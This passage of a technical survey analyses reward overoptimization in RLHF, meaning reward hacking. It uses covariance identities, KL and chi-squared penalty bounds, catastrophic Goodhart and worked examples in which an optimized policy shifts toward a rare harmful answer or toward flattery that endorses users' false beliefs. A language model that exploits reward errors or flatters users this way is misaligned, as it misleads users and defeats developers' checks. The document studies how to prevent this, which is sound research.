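$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(y)-g(y'))\,(r(y)-r(y'))\big].$$

When $g$ is the true reward and the ranking is correct, the two factors never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. When $g$ is the proxy reward, the covariance is the variance of $r$, so the proxy reward rises with $\beta$ whether or not the ranking is correct. The KL divergence also rises, at the rate $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\beta}(r)$. Reward overoptimization therefore begins where the covariance between true and proxy reward stops being positive.

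The guarantee covers the probability of bad responses as well as the average. Let $g$ be 1 for responses whose true reward is below some level $c$, and 0 for the rest. With a correct ranking, $g$ never increases as the proxy reward rises, so its covariance with $r$ is zero or negative. The probability of a response worse than $c$ therefore never goes up, for any choice of $c$. A correct ranking over all responses thus rules out a policy that does better on average but causes a disaster more often. The argument applies to each prompt separately, so it also holds for many prompts.

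In best-of-n sampling, adding one more sample either leaves the selected response in place or replaces it with one that has a higher proxy reward, and so at least as high a true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to several sampling methods, proving that the average of any increasing function of the proxy reward never falls as optimization gets stronger.

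*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimized policy has a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference policy if the proxy correctly orders every pair of responses with unequal true rewards. The result assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good. The paper also gives conditions under which comparisons produce such a proxy. The majority preference on each pair must agree with the true reward, and every pair must have some chance of being compared. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the vote shares must also fit the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise the fitted reward follows the Borda order and can reverse a majority preference, as in the earlier five-voter example.

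Nishimori and colleagues note that their guarantee assumes unlimited data. But even unlimited data would not help if some responses are never compared, or if the majority prefers the worse response. PO and PMC can hold in both cases.

### A response that nobody compared

In an invented example, a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. People have compared A, B and C but not D, and the reward ranks those three correctly.

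| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.400 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.299 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 8 | −10 |

The reward model has to give D some score, and that score can be high even if the model ranks A, B and C correctly. Suppose it has learned to count the specific details in an answer. A has two, B has one and C has none, and among these three, more detail is better. D has eight invented details, and a person who relies on them comes to harm. The model still scores D highest because it applies the same rule, even though more detail does not make D a better answer.

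To find the policy at $\beta=1$, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r}$:

$$0.300\,e^{2}=2.217,\quad 0.400\,e^{1}=1.087,\quad 0.299\,e^{0}=0.299,\quad 0.001\,e^{8}=2.981.$$

These sum to $Z=6.584$, and dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of 0.337, 0.165, 0.045 and 0.453. The expected true reward is then

$$0.337\times 1+0.165\times 0.5+0.045\times 0-0.453\times 10\approx-4.1.$$

The KL divergence follows from $\mathrm{KL}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\log Z$, which here is $4.46-1.88\approx 2.6$ nats. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

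| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.376 | 0.391 | 0.227 | 0.006 | 1.19 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.361 | 0.164 | 0.030 | 1.49 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.337 | 0.165 | 0.045 | 0.453 | 4.46 | −4.1 | 2.6 |

At first, the policy improves because A gains probability from C. The covariance between true and proxy reward is 0.23 under the reference policy. It falls to zero at about $\beta=0.20$, where the true reward peaks at 0.518, and to −0.11 at $\beta=0.25$. Beyond about $\beta=0.34$, the optimized policy is worse than the reference policy. At that point, D makes up only one response in a hundred, and the KL divergence is about 0.05 nats.

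PO and PMC hold throughout because the reward agrees with any preference that voters share among A, B and C. The raters would also be unlikely to see D by chance. If developers sample four responses to the prompt from the reference policy, D is among them 0.4% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that a learned reward also has to generalize from selected prompts to new ones and from the sampled annotators to a wider population, so such a gap can also arise in other ways.

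One might hope that D's rarity would protect the policy, but it does not help much. The odds of D against A are

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(D)}{\pi_\beta(A)}=\frac{0.001}{0.300}\,e^{(8-2)\beta},$$

and they reach one at $\beta=\log(300)/6\approx 0.95$. If D were a thousand times rarer still, with a reference probability of one in a million, they would reach one at $\beta\approx 2.1$. The protection grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the effect of the reward gap is exponential. For the same reason, the KL penalty puts a finite price on D. Even a policy that produced nothing but D would be only $\log(1{,}000)\approx 6.9$ nats from the reference policy.

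### The total change as a covariance

The derivative describes a small increase in $\beta$. Shapira and colleagues also give the whole change from the reference policy to the optimized one. Subtract $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$ from the formula for $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]$ and put both terms over the common denominator $Z(\beta)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]}{Z(\beta)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(\beta)}.$$

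Optimization therefore makes a behavior more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{\beta r}$ under the reference policy. In the four-response example at $\beta=1$, the covariance of true reward with $e^{r}$ is −30.3. Dividing by 6.584 gives −4.6, which is the change in mean true reward from 0.49 to −4.1.

For a behavior that a response either shows or does not, the identity takes a simpler form. Let $p$ be the share of reference responses that show the behavior. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those responses, and $m_0$ its average among the rest. Then

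$$\text{change in the behavior's share}=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(\beta)}.$$

Shapira and colleagues treat the factor $p(1-p)$ as a protection because there is effectively nothing to amplify if the reference policy almost never shows the behavior. That holds only while the rewards are moderate. For response D, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.001, but $m_1$ is 2,981 and $m_0$ is 3.6, so D's share rises by 45 percentage points.

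When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, so the change is approximately $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,r)$. Its direction then depends only on average rewards. Sufficiently weak optimization makes the behavior more common if responses that show it have a higher mean reward than the rest.

Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the change. The following numbers illustrate a family of counterexamples from Shapira and colleagues. A user states a false belief, and 10% of the reference policy's responses endorse it. Every endorsing response has reward 1. Among the responses that correct the user, 99% have reward 0 and 1% have reward 5. Endorsing responses have the higher mean reward (1 against 0.05), so they become more common at first. The middle column below gives their share as $\beta$ grows. The right column swaps the rewards, so that every correction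 has reward 1, while 99% of endorsements have reward 0 and 1% have reward 5.

| $\beta$ | Endorsing share, a few corrections score 5 | Endorsing share, a few endorsements score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 11% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 77% |

The reversal happens because $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of an exponential. A response with reward 5 has a weight of $e^{2.5}\approx 12$ at $\beta=0.5$ and $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ at $\beta=2$, where the one response in a hundred contributes nearly all of its group's average. The covariance in the derivative is an average over the current policy's responses. A strongly optimized policy produces mostly responses from the top of the reward scale, so the outcome then depends on which behavior is more common at the very top.

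The right column is the dangerous case because developers who tested this policy at $\beta=0.5$ would find that optimization had reduced the false endorsements and might reasonably decide to optimize harder.

The curve can also turn more than once. Suppose we add a fifth response E to the four-response example, with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 14 and a true reward of 5. The expected true reward is about −2.7 at $\beta=1$ but 4.9 at $\beta=2$, because E has displaced D. We therefore cannot infer from a measurement at one optimization strength whether the true reward will be higher or lower at another.

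### The same identity for best-of-n

Best-of-n has its own version of the identity. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a random reference response scores no higher than $y$, and suppose that no two draws tie. For best-of-n to output $y$, one of the $n$ draws must be $y$, and each of the other $n-1$ must score lower. There are $n$ choices for which draw it is, so best-of-n multiplies the reference probability of $y$ by $n\,U(y)^{n-1}$. These factors average to one, which gives the result of Shapira and colleagues:

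$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{\,n-1}\big).$$

As $n$ grows, $U^{n-1}$ shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-ranked responses, so the direction of change can reverse here too. But the weight depends only on a response's rank, not on its score, and it never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n can make a response at most $n$ times as common as before.

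The cap makes a large difference to the four-response example. With eight samples, D's share is 0.8% and the expected true reward is 0.88, the highest for any $n$. With 100 samples, D's share is 9.5% and the expected true reward is −0.05. With 1,000, they are 63% and −6.0. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference policy can also have very different expected true rewards. The best-of-8 policy has a divergence of 0.97 nats, and a KL-regularized policy with the same divergence has an expected true reward of about −1.3, because it moves much more probability to D.

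Khalaf and colleagues use a zero-covariance condition to decide when to stop. They study soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ candidates and picks one at random with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, so $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$. At the $\lambda$ that maximizes true reward, the covariance between true and proxy reward within the batches of candidates averages to zero. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point numerically. However, it needs a calibration set with both proxy and true scores. Comparisons alone do not provide these scores, but a judge too expensive to use all the time could.

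### The size of the reward

Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. In the four-response example with $\beta=0.1$, the expected true reward is 0.51 with the original scores and −4.1 with the multiplied ones.

If the ranking were correct for all responses, a larger scale would do no harm, because the expected true reward would never fall as $\beta$ grows. The scale matters because it determines how soon an error in the ranking dominates the policy.

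This scale comes partly from the raters, and developers do not usually choose it directly. A Bradley–Terry fit includes the choice sharpness $\eta$ in the reward, so raters whose choices are twice as sharp produce reward gaps twice as large. If a lab replaces careless raters with careful ones and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, it will optimize harder against whatever errors remain. If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, and those choices form a ranking that the reward can express, larger gaps always fit better. The scale then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

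*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), by contrast, argues that a reward need only be right up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scores that keeps their order, because its purpose is to rank a model's outputs. That is enough for best-of-n, which uses only the order, but not for KL-regularized training at a fixed $\beta$. If D's proxy reward were 2.1 instead of 8, the order D, A, B, C would stay the same, but the expected true reward at $\beta=1$ would be 0.74 instead of −4.1. D would not become as likely as A until $\beta\approx 57$.

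*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Bradley–Terry rewards are not necessarily utilities. In its example, training on raw rewards raises the probability of a slightly better response, relative to one that was already very good, by a factor of about ten, although a person would see little difference between them. The paper replaces $r(y)$ with $\log\sigma(r(y)-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the score of a reference response that is already good. This function is nearly linear well below $r_0$ and flattens out above it, which reduces the factor from about ten to 1.01. By default, $r_0$ is the 85th percentile of scores under the reference policy.

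In the four-response example, the 85th percentile is A's score of 2. After the transformation, D leads A by 0.69 instead of 6, and the expected true reward at $\beta=1$ is 0.66. But D still ranks first and overtakes A at about $\beta=8.3$, so the transformation only delays the failure.

Developers can also remove the dependence on scale by adjusting $\beta$ until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence. The rewards $r$ and $10\,r$ produce the same set of policies as $\beta$ varies, so they give the same policy at any divergence. The adjustment only corrects for multiplying the reward by a constant, since a transformation that changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards produces a different set of policies.

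### A mistake that all the raters share

More comparisons would eventually expose response D, but they do not help if the raters prefer the worse response. Suppose some responses to a prompt flatter the user by agreeing with a false belief, the others correct it, and every rater prefers the flattering ones. PO then requires the reward to rank the flattering responses higher, and PMC can require the same when only a majority prefers them.

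Let 10% of the reference policy's responses be flattering, and let their reward be higher than that of the others by 1. The share of flattery after optimization is

$$\frac{0.1\,e^{\beta}}{0.1\,e^{\beta}+0.9},$$

which is 23% at $\beta=1$, 45% at $\beta=2$ and 86% at $\beta=4$. The policy at $\beta=2$ is only about 0.4 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-n has a similar effect. It outputs flattery whenever at least one of the samples is flattering, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 65% of the time with ten.

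A gap of 1 is small for a preference that everyone shares. In the Bradley–Terry model, it means people choose the flattering response 73% of the time. A gap of 3 means they choose it 95% of the time, and at $\beta=2$ it would raise the policy's share of flattering responses to 98%. If raters chose flattery every time, no finite gap would minimize the loss.

Shapira and colleagues work out how the raters' bias becomes a gap in the reward. They pair each agreeing response with a correcting one, compute the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing response, and average over all pairs. If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two groups, so its sign gives the direction of change under weak optimization. If the votes do not fit the model, the sign is still reliable when the average is large enough compared with the fitting error.

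This average can differ in sign from a simple count of wins because it gives great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 80% of the flattering responses are subtle and beat a correction 75% of the time, while the other 20% are blatant and win only one comparison in a thousand. Flattery then wins 60% of the comparisons, but its mean reward is 0.5 lower than that of corrections. Very weak optimization therefore reduces flattery slightly. By $\beta=1$, however, flattery has risen from 10% to 21% of responses, and almost all of it is subtle. The raters' dislike of blatant flattery lowers flattery's average reward but does not stop subtle flattery from spreading.

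Methods for noisy labels do not solve this problem either. Nishimori and colleagues prove that certain loss functions, which they call symmetric, give the same best reward with or without labeling errors, as long as the errors reverse labels at fixed rates below one half. But a taste for flattery reverses labels mainly on pairs where flattery competes with accuracy, and it may reverse most of the labels on those pairs. Nishimori and colleagues leave for future work the case where errors depend on the responses.

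If developers can recognize the unwanted behavior, they can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimized one, among those that endorse false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. They prove that one can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every endorsing response,

$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\;\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

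where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsing and correcting responses. In the example with 10% flattery and a reward gap of 1, the penalty is exactly 1, and the share of flattery returns to 10%. The corrected reward no longer ranks flattery above accuracy, so it violates PO with respect to the raters' votes. It also depends on information that the votes do not contain, namely which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them. A classifier would have to supply this in practice, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimization could then exploit the classifier's own errors.

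## Theorems on KL regularization when the reward is wrong

Unlike correcting the reward, using a KL penalty doesn't require developers to know which behavior they want to prevent, because the penalty discourages every departure from the reference policy. Several theorems show how much this protects against reward errors that nobody has noticed.

### A limit on how likely any response can become

Suppose all the rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width $R$. In the closed-form policy, the weight $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and its average $Z$ can differ by a factor of at most $e^{\beta R}$, so

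$$e^{-\beta R}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{\beta R}.$$

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound holds whether the reward is right or wrong. With $R=1$ and $\beta=5$, no response becomes more than about 148 times as likely as before.

In the worst case, every response showing a behavior with reference probability $p$ gets the highest reward and every other response gets the lowest. The policy then shows the behavior with probability $p\,e^{\beta R}/(1-p+p\,e^{\beta R})$. For $p=10^{-6}$, this is 0.015% at $\beta R=5$, 2.2% at $\beta R=10$ and 99.8% at $\beta R=20$. KL regularization gives strong protection when $\beta R$ is small, but the protection mostly disappears once $\beta R$ passes $\log(1/p)$, which is 13.8 here.

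A new aggregation rule would change this bound only if it changed the range of the scores. Wu and colleagues show that the bound also holds for a method that doesn't fit a reward. The method learns how often people prefer one response to another, then looks for a policy that no rival policy can beat, with a KL penalty on both policies. The resulting policy satisfies the same bound with $R=1$, because each response's score is a win rate between 0 and 1.

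### What a KL budget allows

Developers often choose a KL divergence to aim for and adjust $\beta$ to reach it. If a policy raises the probability of some behavior from $p$ to $q$, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It equals this minimum when the policy leaves the relative probabilities unchanged among the responses that show the behavior, and among those that do not. Setting the formula equal to the budget and solving for $q$ gives the largest share the budget allows.

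| KL budget (nats) | Largest share, $p$ = one in a million | Largest share, $p$ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 26% | 17% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

Making the behavior a thousand times rarer reduces these shares by less than half. The optimization method matters more. Best-of-60,000 also has a divergence of about 10 nats, but it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to only about 6%, because it can make a response at most 60,000 times as likely.

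If the KL budget is an average over prompts, a policy can also concentrate its changes on a few prompts. With an average of 1 nat, it could match the reference policy on 93% of prompts and show the one-in-a-million behavior every time on the other 7%.

This calculation does not use the reward, so no aggregation rule can change what the budget allows. A better rule could only make optimization less likely to favor the harmful behavior.

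The calculation also takes the reference probability as given, but that probability comes from a learned imitation of human writing. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), regularizing to such an imitator prevents an action only when it is known that the person being imitated would never take it. The paper proposes a "pessimistic" imitator that also avoids actions the person might never take. KL regularization to that imitator is at least as strict as regularization to the person's own policy. However, it may leave no acceptable action in some situations, and the system would then have to ask a human for help.

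### Errors with heavy tails

The ratio bound assumes a bounded reward, but nothing in Bradley–Terry fitting limits the scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens without a bound. They write the proxy reward as $V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0,$$

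which means that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

Their first theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy stays within the budget and has an average proxy reward above the target.

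The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$, and scale up the responses with rewards above $t$ until their total probability is $c/t$. These responses contribute at least $c$ to the average reward. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(r>t)}.$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which gives an average reward of 1.5. With $c=10$, each policy in this table raises the average above 16.

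| Threshold $t$ | Probability of exceeding $t$ before | After | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail, the same construction would cost close to 10 nats at every high threshold.

A companion theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference policy, a limit on the KL divergence also limits its average, which approaches its reference value as the divergence goes to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, the policies in the table keep their high proxy reward as $t$ rises, while their true reward approaches that of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good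 measure once it becomes a target. Neither theorem assumes that the error and the true reward are independent.

The result proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too.

They also prove a positive result, which does require independence. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence matters because the policy weights responses by $e^{\beta(V+X)}=e^{\beta V}e^{\beta X}$. When $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $V$, so $V$ rises as if the policy were optimizing it directly. If $V$ is normal with variance 1 and $X$ is normal with variance 4, the average true reward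 rises by $\beta$ and the average error by $4\beta$. Four fifths of the proxy gain is error, yet more optimization always helps. (The limit requires tails lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. With exponential tails, no optimal policy exists beyond some finite $\beta$.)

Light tails do not help much without independence. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ is normal with variance 1, and the error has variance 4 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of $V$, so the proxy is unbiased. But nearly all the highest proxy rewards come from responses with $V$ between −1 and 1, so strong optimization never raises the average true reward above 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a larger $V$ still helps a response reach a high proxy reward within that interval. Response D in the previous section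 is a simpler example. With only four responses, the reward is bounded and therefore light-tailed, but the true reward still falls to −4.1.

Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) do not restrict the tails of the scores, so whether a different aggregation rule would avoid catastrophic Goodhart depends on the scores it gives. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces each score $r$ with $\operatorname{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}$. This keeps the responses in the same order, so it does not affect PO or PMC. But when $\kappa$ is above 2, it turns normally distributed scores into heavy-tailed ones. In training with a KL penalty, the heavier-tailed versions led to a collapse in the measured true reward.

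Conversely, using Borda scores as the reward would rule out heavy tails, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. But bounding the reward can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose reward is clipped profit, so gains or losses beyond the clipping limits would not change its reward any further. A new rule would help meet the conditions of their positive result if it made the errors independent of the true reward, but neither axiom requires that.

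### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to a realistic reference policy. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

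Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search did not find the extreme rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

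This evidence concerns the reward rather than its error, although light tails in the reward make heavy tails in the error unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the tail depends on which policy generates the responses. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find token sequences that exploit a newer reward model, the policy's rewards had a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, despite a KL penalty.

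If the tails are light, the positive theorem seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that strong optimization lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the independence assumption fails, because responses with large errors also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards.

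### From reward error to regret

Regret is the true reward lost by using the learned policy instead of the best available one. A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still lead to high regret, because optimization changes how often the policy produces each response.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this effect. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of responses on which the reward model learned, and let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward on that distribution. For a new policy $\pi$, one can compute the average error by reweighting the training responses by $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{train}}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

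$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-r_{\text{true}}]\big|=\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{train}}}[w\,(r-r_{\text{true}})]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon,\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{train}}}[w^2].$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 when the policy matches the training distribution, and it grows as the policy moves to responses that were rare in training. It equals $1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{train}})$, where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the training distribution.

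If developers choose the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest proxy reward, they miss the best policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ only if the proxy overrates $\hat\pi$ or underrates $\pi_{\text{best}}$, so the regret is at most $\big(\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}+\sqrt{C(\pi_{\text{best}})}\big)\,\varepsilon$. Low average error therefore guarantees low regret when the training data covers every policy that optimization could choose. If each possible response has a training probability of at least $p_{\min}$, no coefficient exceeds $1/p_{\min}$, and an error far below $\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ is enough to keep regret low.

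Without such coverage, even a small average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a response with a training probability of one in a million has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1, while every other response has a true and proxy reward of 0.9. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, but the policy that maximizes the proxy always produces the bad response, and its regret is 0.9.

KL regularization gives some protection against errors in the reward model. When the reward model learns from the reference policy's responses, the ratio bound implies that the coverage coefficient satisfies $C(\pi^*)\le e^{\beta R}$, so optimization can amplify the error by at most $e^{\beta R/2}$, which is 12 at $\beta R=5$ and 148 at $\beta R=10$. A KL budget alone gives no comparable guarantee. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million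 behavior to 9.5%. Its coverage coefficient is then about 9,000, which allows the error to grow 95-fold.

In the previous section's four-response example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.85, and at $\beta=1$ the amplification factor is 14. The bound on the average error under the optimized policy is therefore 12, and the actual average error is 8.6.

Changing the aggregation rule can change $\varepsilon$, but for a given policy it does not change the factor that multiplies $\varepsilon$. The effect on $\varepsilon$ is also uncertain, because a reward can satisfy PO and PMC and still reproduce the raters' mistakes.

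In Tang and colleagues' analysis, new prompts contribute their own coverage factor, which multiplies the factor for new responses. They also consider the effect of clipping. Many training programs clip the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each sampled response to keep training stable, which also caps the penalty. If the cap is 5, a policy that always produces a one-in-a-million behavior gets a penalty of 5 nats instead of 13.8. Sampling more prompts and responses does not remove this mismatch. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to neural networks that learn their own features, and bounds the regret of the policy that the fitted reward induces.

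### A penalty that matches the error

Since the chi-squared divergence determines how far reward error can grow, one could penalize that divergence directly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak and propose this change. If the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\{0,\;1+\beta\,(r(x,y)-\lambda)\},$$

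where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response can now become at most $1+\beta R$ times as likely, so the limit grows linearly with $\beta$ instead of exponentially.

The difference is large in the four-response example, where the rare and harmful response D has the highest proxy reward.

| $\beta$ | D's share, KL | True reward, KL | D's share, chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
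|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.52 | 0.3% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 45% | −4.1 | 0.8% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 100% | −10 | 2.1% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 100% | −10 | 6.3% | 0.31 |

The same $\beta$ does not apply the same optimization pressure under both penalties, but chi-squared also gives the better result when each penalty uses its best $\beta$ (0.75 against 0.52). The penalty still does not correct the ranking. Beyond about $\beta=7$, the policy is worse than the reference policy, which has a true reward of 0.49, and with enough optimization the policy produces only D.

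The chi-squared divergence also detects the policies that produce catastrophic Goodhart. Across the three policies in the earlier table, it rises from about $10^4$ to $10^8$ while the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003.

The main guarantee from Huang and colleagues concerns χPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that combines the two penalties and changes one line of the algorithm. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy $\pi'$ is, up to constants and logarithmic terms, at most

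$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')}{n}}.$$

The guarantee depends only on the coverage of $\pi'$ (single-policy coverage), so the data need not cover every policy that optimization might choose. The learned policy competes with any policy whose responses are well represented in the data, including the reference policy, for which $C=1$. With a KL penalty, by contrast, the guarantee generally depends on the worst-covered policy under consideration.

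Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safe response that has probability 1/2 and two others, one good and one bad, that each have probability $1/(2n)$. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in $n$ comparisons, so the fitted reward may favor the bad one. A KL-regularized policy gives the bad response as much probability as the safe one at $\beta=2\log n$, which is about 18 for $n=10{,}000$. With the chi-squared penalty, the bad response gets a probability of only about 0.3% even at $\beta=\sqrt n$, which is 100 for the same $n$. In a more elaborate example in the paper, the KL penalty fails at every $\beta$.

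The theorem assumes that the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward as the hidden value, which removes the aggregation problem. If the raters share a taste for flattery, the theorem guarantees a policy that is good by that taste. A more general aggregation method would not strengthen the conclusion either. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences need not come from a single reward, single-policy coverage is no longer enough to find a policy that no rival beats.

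Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar penalty without assuming anything about votes. They require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ under the reference policy. Let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward from the reference policy to $\pi$, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. They prove that

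$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

If the right side is positive, the true reward has improved. In the four-response example, $\rho$ is 0.55. For the chi-squared policy at $\beta=1$, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.22. For the KL policy at the same $\beta$, the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 7.1, and the actual loss is 4.6. A new aggregation rule would improve this guarantee if it raised $\rho$, but developers would need some measurements of the true reward to tell whether it did.

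### Later results and disputes

Wu and colleagues prove that a KL-regularized policy can be learned efficiently from raw estimates under single-policy coverage, with no extra caution about responses that are rare in the data. The result holds for both Bradley–Terry votes and general preferences. Despite the apparent conflict, it is compatible with the claim that KL is too weak, because they measure success by the KL-regularized objective, not by true reward alone, and treat $\beta$ as fixed. With $\beta$ fixed, the ratio bound keeps every candidate policy within a factor of $e^{\beta}$ of the reference policy, so the reference data covers them all to some extent. Their bound for learning with fresh comparisons explicitly contains $e^{\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=10$. In theory, KL works well as long as $\beta$ times the reward range stays small.

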